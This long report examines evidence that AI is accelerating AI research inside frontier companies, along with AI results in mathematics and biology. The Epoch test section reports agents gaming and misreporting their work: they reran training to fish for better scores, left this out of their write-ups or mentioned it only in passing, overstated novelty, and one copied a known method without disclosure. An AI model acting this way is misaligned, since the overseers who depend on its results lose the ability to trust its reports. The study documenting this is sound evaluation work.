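If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Doubling the pace of progress takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times.

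Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, steady hiring and more computing power made up for the rising difficulty of new ideas. Hiring hasn't sped up to match the new pace, so AI has to provide a growing uplift to maintain that pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, the labour uplift needed is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that staff reported, but accepts that it could be substantially more or less.

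Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with their reading, thinking and talking sped up as well as their programming. This is much more than the help of nine extra colleagues, who would need meetings and would duplicate some of each other's work. If better models then increase the uplift further, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

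The calculation shows what labour uplift would be needed if AI labour explained the speed-up, but it can't show that staff actually work ten times faster. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought even a fourfold uplift of this kind was very unlikely with the models then available. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagreed even with that.

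### What a sevenfold uplift would be worth

Karthik Tadepalli, whose model separates AI's capability from its efficiency, at first largely confirmed METR's findings. In explaining them, he showed that a sevenfold labour uplift would be enough for AI to speed up overall progress by about 1.6 times. By late November he had changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the sevenfold figure has absurd consequences.

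His test is to ask how many researchers a company would sacrifice to keep its best AI. His figures fit a simple rule:

labour uplift ≈ 1 / √(share of researchers kept)

The square root accounts for the effort wasted when many people work in parallel. Under this rule, a company needs four times as many researchers to match a team that works twice as fast, and 49 times as many to match one that works seven times as fast. Giving up an AI that makes everyone seven times faster would therefore be as bad as losing 98% of the researchers, and Anthropic would rather lose those researchers than its AI.

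Tadepalli does a similar calculation for experiment compute, using a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A sevenfold fall in labour would cut progress by a factor of 7^0.55, or about 2.9, and losing 91% of experiment compute would have the same effect. The table extends both calculations to other levels of uplift.

| Labour uplift from AI | Researchers worth giving up to keep it | Experiment compute worth giving up to keep it |
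|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 41% | 27% |
| 2 times | 75% | 57% |
| 4 times | 94% | 82% |
| 7 times | 98% | 91% |
| 12 times | 99% | 95% |

Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject these trades if asked directly. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of compute, which implies an uplift of about 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, that uplift would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. Tadepalli thinks the true effect was larger, but not by much.

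He also explains why staff might overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. He wrote his review of METR's work in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. That fivefold gain came from a single burst of work that suited AI especially well. The question's wording may matter too, since people who say that AI makes them 12 times as productive might hesitate to call themselves 1,100% more productive.

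This is a good reason to distrust the Slack polls, but the 98% figure depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If doubling the number of researchers doubled the speed of research, losing a sevenfold uplift would be like losing 86% of the staff, which is still startling but less absurd. The OpenAI answers probably understate the total benefit, because the question compared the best AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. They also come from a different company. The public evidence fits an uplift anywhere from 1.3 to 10, a range too wide to show whether AI labour alone could have doubled Anthropic's pace.

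### Experiment compute

If AI labour did not provide the whole speed-up, Tadepalli's main candidate for the rest is experiment compute, the computing power Anthropic uses to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, he points out, not in experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its earlier trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in what AI contributes.

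Anthropic would have had good reason to add experiment compute. A researcher who once programmed one experiment a day and can now program five needs more chips to run them. The interview about skipped experiments fits this account, since the researchers who began trying far more ideas must have been running more tests. Tadepalli thinks it would be strange for a company not to change its plans for its researchers' chip supply when they became drastically more productive.

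Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates how the acceleration would be divided between AI labour and experiment compute. If AI multiplies research labour by the same factor as the company multiplies experiment compute, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting gain and compute for 45%, based on the model's exponents. Applying that 55% share to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI labour. If the rate of progress had doubled, AI labour would have raised it to about 1.4 times the old rate, instead of 1.8.

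Cotra's result also changes if experiment compute rises in step with labour. The square root no longer applies, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes only two to three times the labour. The required uplift is then near the bottom of Kwa's range and well below what staff reported.

The weak point in this argument is that chips are scarce. Anthropic would have had to buy or rent more, or take them from training and paying customers. If each doubling of experiment compute made further compute about two and a half times as expensive, the best choice would be a much smaller increase, and about 80% of the credit would belong to AI labour after all. For example, with a fourfold labour uplift, experiment compute would rise to only about 1.5 times its old path.

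Data on how Anthropic has allocated its chips over time could settle much of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures the company proposes to publish, and gives a snapshot of its current figures. A single snapshot can't show whether experiment compute grew faster than usual in 2026, but a series going back to 2024 could. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company.

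AI might still deserve credit for the gains from the extra chips, because the chips would have been less useful without AI to write the experiments. But whether the gains came from AI or chips matters for future progress. If faster research needs more chips at every step, AI can't keep accelerating its own development through software alone, and the pace depends on how quickly companies can get hardware. Tadepalli adds that limits on research compute would then be a more effective form of regulation.

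In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models largely closed the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models. Tadepalli sees this as another reason to doubt that AI labour is decisive, because OpenAI and Anthropic should have pulled away if better internal models kept a company ahead. He concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind. DeepMind may also have caught up by using more chips or better methods, in which case AI could be speeding up Anthropic's research as METR believes without giving Anthropic a lasting lead.

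### AI research and other kinds of expertise

Even if METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, its findings concern the automation of AI research. The claim about the human-led era also requires TED-AI, which is AI that is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the forecasting model that Lifland and colleagues use, TED-AI is one more milestone of AI research, so evidence that AI research is accelerating automatically moves its forecast date earlier. Tadepalli objects that this link between faster AI research and TED-AI is exactly what people with longer timelines dispute.

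AI research gives quick and clear feedback, but nobody can run thousands of trial versions of a hospital closure or a ceasefire negotiation. The results may take years to appear, and experts disagree about which results were good. Automated researchers could analyse existing records faster than people can, but they would still have to wait for new outcomes.

Suppose TED-AI required six years of algorithmic research at the old pace and, at the same time, four years of collecting data from other fields. Doubling the pace of research would cut the research to three years, but TED-AI would still take four because of the data collection. Doubling the pace again would make no difference. If collecting the data took only one year, the first doubling would cut the wait from six years to three, and the second would cut it to a year and a half.

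Automated researchers might also reduce the need for such data by finding methods that learn from fewer examples or that carry skills over from checkable tasks to other work. METR's evidence can't show whether they will, since it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Tadepalli thinks a bottleneck in less clearly defined tasks is plausible but does not claim to have settled the question. METR's figures give people who already expected AI's research skills to carry over a reason to move their forecasts earlier, but they are also consistent with the view that progress will stall outside AI research.

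## What AI companies report about AI in their own research

METR could publish only part of what it saw at Anthropic, so most public evidence about AI inside the leading companies comes from the companies themselves. In 2026, Anthropic reported that AI writes most of its code and leads about a quarter of its research and development, and OpenAI reported that its agents finish fewer than half of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, unless someone helps. People at both companies still set the goals.

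### Code and research at Anthropic

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company counts lines of production code that it can trace to Claude. It considers this figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generates some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

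AI can write a large share of the code without a large gain in productivity. A 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog includes a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain.

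Another measure covers research as well as programming. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. A task counts if Claude completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

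Even a task that Claude leads therefore starts with a person's request. The highest level of automation on the scale would be an AI system that designed and developed its own successor without people. Anthropic says it has not reached that level, mainly because Claude still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals.

The jump from 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how quickly Claude's contribution grew. If Claude did 45% of a typical task in March and 55% in August, many tasks would move from "helped" to "led" even though Claude was doing only slightly more of each one.

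The 26% also limits how much time this kind of work could save. If the tasks that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the same work would take 74% as long, and researchers would be about 1.35 times as productive. To make them twice as productive, AI would also have to make the work that people still lead about 1.5 times as fast. To reach the tenfold labour uplift that Cotra inferred from METR's assessment, it would have to make that work 7.4 times as fast.

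### OpenAI's jagged frontier

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. The subtitle refers to how uneven agents' abilities are. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in the November data, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

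OpenAI's main data come from real tasks that its researchers gave to agents. In the September report, an AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The first two rows of the table show the November success rates that The Rundown AI reports. The last two rows come from fitting METR's type of curve to those rates, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

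| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's benchmark horizons, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they require extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Still, it is plausible that agents began to complete many long tasks they previously could not, but remained unreliable on short ones.

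The tasks researchers gave agents also changed between March and October. If researchers learned which jobs suit agents, success rates would have risen even without better models. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time, which would have lowered success rates within each group if the classifier missed some of the added difficulty. The published figures do not separate these opposing effects.

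In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A month later, its agents were completing only 35% of tasks of that length without help. These results are compatible with the announcement because the definition allows human direction and sets no success rate, but the description of an intern that can do several days' work might lead people to expect more.

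OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The Rundown AI reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. At the October rate, a researcher would use $600,000 worth in a year of 250 working days. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures show how much work researchers try to hand over, but not how useful the results are, since time an agent spends on a useless experiment counts the same as time spent making a discovery.

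The OpenAI survey that Tadepalli cited gives a better idea of how much researchers value this help. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to have three months of access to frontier agents rather than an older model, and the median answers were 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. In the model Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration, losing that many staff would slow software progress by about 13%, and losing that much computing power by about 15%. People may be reluctant to sacrifice colleagues even hypothetically, but they have less reason to feel that way about chips, so the closeness of the two results suggests that this reluctance did not distort the answers much.

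The interviews in the November report are more mixed. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate important insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

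### Google's data and Naam's comparison

Google has published less about its own research, but it describes similarly wide use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement from Google that it uses AI, to varying degrees, for nearly all of its programming, technical design and search for research ideas. The paper also cites a figure from Google's parent company, Alphabet, that half of Google's new code was AI-generated by early 2026. In the autumn, Google also released data on how its AI performs on real work. The data are in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document that describes the model and its test results.

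In November 2026 Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's internal results with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. Because METR's tests contain few very long tasks, he used METR-style horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, implied horizons more than 110 times as long.

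Naam also estimates that the world's best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above.

If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would delay dates based on benchmarks by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. In that case, the delay would lengthen over time. But the evidence for a growing gap depends on the 80% threshold, since OpenAI's success rates for longer tasks imply fast growth at 50%.

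### How much the objections explain

One of three objections Naam lists to his own comparison is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. Converting index points to hours could easily give a result that is wrong by a factor of two or more, particularly at task lengths where METR has few tasks. But some of the gap remains without any conversion. METR directly estimated an 80% horizon of about one hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is already five times OpenAI's 12 minutes, although OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by the autumn. Errors from using the index could therefore account for part of the 33-fold gap, but probably not all.

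Anthropic might also be far ahead of the other two companies, in which case their data would understate what the best AI can do. This is a reasonable objection to the figure of 133, which compares OpenAI's internal results with the best model from any company. It does little to explain the figure of 33, which compares those results with the benchmark estimate for OpenAI's own model. Anthropic could test the objection by publishing success rates by task length, as OpenAI has done.

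The remaining objection, that some real tasks are impossible, could explain much more than the other two. Everyday research includes requests to fix a bug in somebody else's system or to find an effect that doesn't exist. METR bases its task times mostly on people's successful attempts, so its tests contain few such requests. The table shows how impossible tasks would affect a hypothetical agent that, on possible tasks, has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

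| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 hours | 1 hour |
| 10% | 10 hours | 15 minutes |
| 15% | 8 hours | 4 minutes |
| 20% | 6 hours | none |

If 10% of tasks are impossible, the agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it does that only on very short tasks. If about one task in six were impossible, this agent's 80% horizon would shrink 33-fold, while its 50% horizon would shrink by less than two thirds. A constant share of impossible tasks would also hold back growth in the 80% horizon much more than in the 50% horizon, which is the pattern in OpenAI's data.

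This makes the 80% horizon on real work a poor guide to an agent's ability, but it doesn't show that agents are as good as benchmarks imply. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Human researchers also learn to recognise a hopeless task or ask the colleague who has the missing information. An agent that cannot do so will waste time and computing power in a real laboratory, even if it scores well on solvable problems. The evidence doesn't include how often OpenAI's and Google's own researchers succeed at the same tasks.

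### From delegated tasks to faster progress

In September 2026 Arvind Narayanan argued that delegating tasks differs from automating a process, which in turn differs from speeding up progress. The companies' data include examples of both differences. Anthropic's engineers have delegated most of their coding, but people still had to review the code, and review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. OpenAI's agents write code, monitor training runs and answer technical questions, but the company found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output.

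Automated work can also grow without replacing much human work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic says the work would not otherwise have been done. Suppose a team has 100 hours of work and Claude leads 10 of them. If Claude then does 22 hours of extra cleanup, its share rises from 10% to 26%, although the team's original work is no more automated than before. The fixes may be valuable, but counting them as four years of saved labour would overstate how much the company has sped up.

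More research activity does not guarantee faster progress. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown considerably. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress will probably rise less than its measures of activity, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

In response to Narayanan's argument, Anthropic accepts that people may keep choosing the problems, but argues that most AI progress comes from incremental work, in which researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. New ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and AI can do more and more of the work in between. If directing a project is 5% of the work and AI does the other 95%, one researcher can direct 20 projects instead of one.

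This is a strong reason to expect at least some acceleration without full automation. But twenty times as many projects would not produce twenty times the progress. They would need many more chips for experiments, and researchers presumably start with their best ideas, so the twentieth project is likely to be less valuable than the first. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue.

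Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. The company took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked Claude models to propose a next step based only on what had happened before. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's proposal better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge does not simply favour Claude, but it also shows that the models usually failed to match the researchers' good choices.

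People who expect rapid acceleration can therefore accept Narayanan's distinctions and still argue that the gaps are closing. Chan and colleagues cite some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The argument for rapid acceleration depends on choosing ideas becoming automated as coding did, and Anthropic concedes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods can achieve that.

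### Different definitions and voluntary reports

The companies' headline percentages measure different things, so a reader can't rank the companies by them.

| Figure | What counts | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 26% of research and development work (August) | Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision | Partly Claude |
| Anthropic: 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions (May) | The agent clearly succeeds without corrections | Claude |
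| OpenAI: 46% of delegated tasks of 2 to 4 hours (October) | The agent succeeds without anyone stepping in | An AI classifier, by the method of the September report |

Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% are not directly comparable, because Anthropic groups sessions by how open-ended they are and OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need, and an open-ended problem can take only ten minutes. OpenAI's 46% also covers only work that researchers chose to delegate, whereas Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research and development.

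Self-assessment can inflate such figures. A model may overlook mistakes by another copy of itself that it would also make, and staff may remember the tasks on which AI helped most. Anthropic expected the true benefit in March to be somewhat lower than the fourfold gain its staff estimated, partly because METR had found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. However, OpenAI published its agents' high failure rates and its researchers' complaints, which a company interested only in promotion would have left out.

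No general rule requires companies to publish this information. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A company can stop reporting a measure that becomes embarrassing or commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues write that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to report. Naam wants Anthropic to release data as detailed as OpenAI's.

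*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking several measures together because none is reliable alone, including how companies divide their spending between people and computing, and how researchers spend their time. Data on researchers' time would be especially useful for judging how close AI is to replacing human direction. If people still choose the ideas while AI does the rest, researchers should spend a growing share of their week choosing them. That share should eventually fall if AI starts choosing ideas too, even if the amount of research keeps rising.

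## Tests of AI as a researcher in AI, mathematics and biology

Data from Anthropic and OpenAI can't show whether AI could run a research project by itself, because their staff still set the goals. In 2026 two groups of outside researchers tested this by giving agents whole projects, from first idea to write-up, and the agents did badly. In the same year AI solved dozens of famous open problems in mathematics, many from a single prompt. One likely reason for the difference is that a computer can check a proof line by line, while an expert may need days to judge a research paper.

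### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch cut off their internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time to think of ideas, program and test them, and try again.

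Epoch measured how much of SDPO's gain over the ordinary method each agent achieved. If the ordinary method scored 50 and SDPO scored 70, a new method that scored 53 would get 15%. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, apparently by copying older methods it knew, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and left out gains that came from luck, Sol's figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

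The luck came from repeatedly running nearly the same training. Scores vary a little from run to run, so someone who repeats a useless method ten times and reports the best result will, on average, beat a typical run by about 1.5 standard deviations. Both models wrote in their working notes that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which would cancel much of the intended saving in labour.

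By the time Epoch finished, OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These models scored higher, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method on a partial copy of SDPO without disclosing it, so its score mostly reflects memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Even when Epoch gave the older Fable 5 the paper, it fell short of the published result. The agents therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and implementing it.

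This is one test with one target method. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Epoch also can't reuse the target, because later models may have been trained on descriptions of it. To track progress, it will need a new, equally difficult human invention for each test.

### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that Salvaggio described, in which agents worked on the questions behind unpublished papers. The experiment used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable.

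An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use, plus credits for chips. The original researchers graded its papers as they would conference submissions, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators on the study predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

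The agents lacked judgement about research. They started with sensible hypotheses, close to the ones the human researchers had tried first, but dropped them after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although neither paper met the agents' own standard.

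The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a researcher might have redesigned the study. The AI reviews listed many of the faults that the human graders later found, but mixed the fatal ones in with many minor ones. If an AI reviewer were reliable, developers could train agents to satisfy it, which might help automate research. But Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether this one was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

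Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The two studies used different models, but the agents' incentives also differed, because only Epoch's had a number to beat.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, had already argued that AI is a normal technology. However, the scores were not borderline, and a second agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. The study's main weakness now is its age, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are well behind the best models of December 2026.

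Anonymous peer review would have removed the graders' bias, but it is a poor test because developers can submit several papers and need only one to be accepted. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system whose paper passed review at a workshop of a major conference, but Kirgis and colleagues note that its developers had submitted three papers and one was accepted. If a weak paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of three is accepted is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

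### Where AI did better than researchers

AI has also beaten human experts at some AI research. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, found better ways for a weak supervisor to train a stronger model. People will face this safety problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than they are. In the experiment, a small model labels examples and a larger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the larger model to outperform the small one.

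Anthropic designed the experiment so that agents could get results quickly. The teacher had about half a billion weights and the student about four billion, both tiny by current standards, and each training run took less than two hours. The models judged which of two chat replies was better, whether a piece of mathematics was right and whether a piece of code was right. The researchers could score every attempt because they knew the right answers, which someone supervising a superhuman AI would not. The result shows that agents can search well for supervision methods, but not that those methods will work when nobody can check them.

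Chan and colleagues also report that AI can, in some situations, predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed. This skill is closer to the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing. A company that can test only a tenth of its ideas would gain a lot from knowing which ones to skip. But ranking proposals that people have written is a narrower skill than writing a good proposal or recognising that a project has failed.

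Agents do best when the goal is a single number they can measure within minutes. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. It also found a later-stage training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, reports that Fable 5 beat the best known result for quickly training a small image classifier.

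These searches mostly recombined known methods. The ideas in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* tended to stop improving early, and when the researchers rewarded a model for successful ideas, it settled on simple ones. Prime Intellect, which ran a similar contest between models, found that every winning technique resembled something already in the literature. If Anthropic is right that most AI progress comes from incremental work, this reliance on known methods is less of a limitation. The larger doubt is whether gains on models that train in minutes carry over to models that train for months.

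### Open problems in mathematics

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year and the most in any year was four. The recent pace is equivalent to 64 a year.

The list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, which stops AI companies from choosing the problems that make their models look best. But the ranking measures fame rather than difficulty, and a problem can be famous because people expect progress on it. The pace also can't last on a fixed list, since at 64 a year the remaining 68 problems would all be solved in about 13 months.

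The most famous of them was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November, working with internal Claude models. It concerns a function that begins as an infinite sum,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and that mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Apart from some easily described exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros govern how prime numbers are spread out. The proof means that the best simple estimate of how many primes lie below x is wrong by an amount that grows little faster than √x.

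OpenAI released the largest single batch of results on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the batch covered 372 open problems, with full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

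Counterexamples, single exceptions that disprove a general statement, made up 21% of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder puts them at a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the sceptical explanation that AI mainly searches for counterexamples, a task in which a computer can try candidates much faster than a person.

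### Who chose the problems

People chose nearly all of these problems, but in many cases they did little else. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of its 372 results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If so, the model chose the approach, tried it and decided when to abandon it, which agents did badly in AI research. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't see whether the other prompts contained hints. Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis seems to have involved more human input than a single prompt.

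Choosing a problem can take a lot of work. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, some of them ambiguous. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each. AI companies later took problems from the list. Without Bloom's editing, a model could have ended up solving an unintended version of a question.

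Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, worries that good problems are running out. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but almost none would teach mathematicians anything. The problems on the famous lists built up over generations, and AI is now using them up much faster than people can replace them. If AI learns which questions are worth asking, mathematicians will lose the part of the work they still clearly control. Otherwise, they will keep directing the field and may limit its pace.

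The methods in the new proofs also came partly from people. Roman Sauer, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces a geometric shape with a more flexible object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in an earlier paper, and the model applied it to two problems he thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. Recombining known methods produced only modest gains in Prime Intellect's tests, but here it was enough to solve problems that had defeated specialists.

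Understanding the proofs takes longer than producing them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to follow once mathematicians had absorbed the new ideas. He saw this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI too. If mathematicians could no longer follow their field's results, they would be in a similar position to the power grid managers who approve plans they can't judge.

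### Why a low success rate is enough

A model that fails on nine problems out of ten is still extremely useful in mathematics, because checking an answer can take so little work. OpenAI supplied 42% of its results with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Epoch AI's set of unsolved problems for *FrontierMath* includes only ones where a program can check any proposed solution. One of them is to find a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is very hard, but a computer can check one by comparing about 223,000 pairs of rows.

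If an expert instead needed three days to judge each attempt, as a careful reader of a research paper might, finding the 372 successes among 4,000 attempts would take 12,000 working days, or about 48 years. An AI researcher that was right one time in ten would then take up more of experts' time than it saved, unless it could recognise its own failures.

Mathematicians already have some of this burden. *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protests against a contest at the California Institute of Technology in which participants would use AI on open research problems. It complains that companies announce results quickly and leave mathematicians to verify, explain and sometimes discredit them without pay. Automatic checking works best in mathematics, but more than half of OpenAI's 372 results came without a complete Lean proof, so the complaint still applies.

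### Proteins and an enzyme system

Biologists also accept low success rates when a laboratory can test many candidates. OpenAI reported in November that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually requires specialised biology models (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, 2026). The proteins were meant to bind to chosen targets, as many drugs do, and laboratory tests showed signs of binding for all five targets. Specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose candidates.

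*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026) reports that about 11% of the designs bound. That is enough for this first step, because if every design had that chance independently, a laboratory that tested 20 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 0.90). Before such a protein can become a medicine, researchers still have to find out whether it has the right effect in the body and whether it is safe, and those tests take much longer and often give unclear answers.

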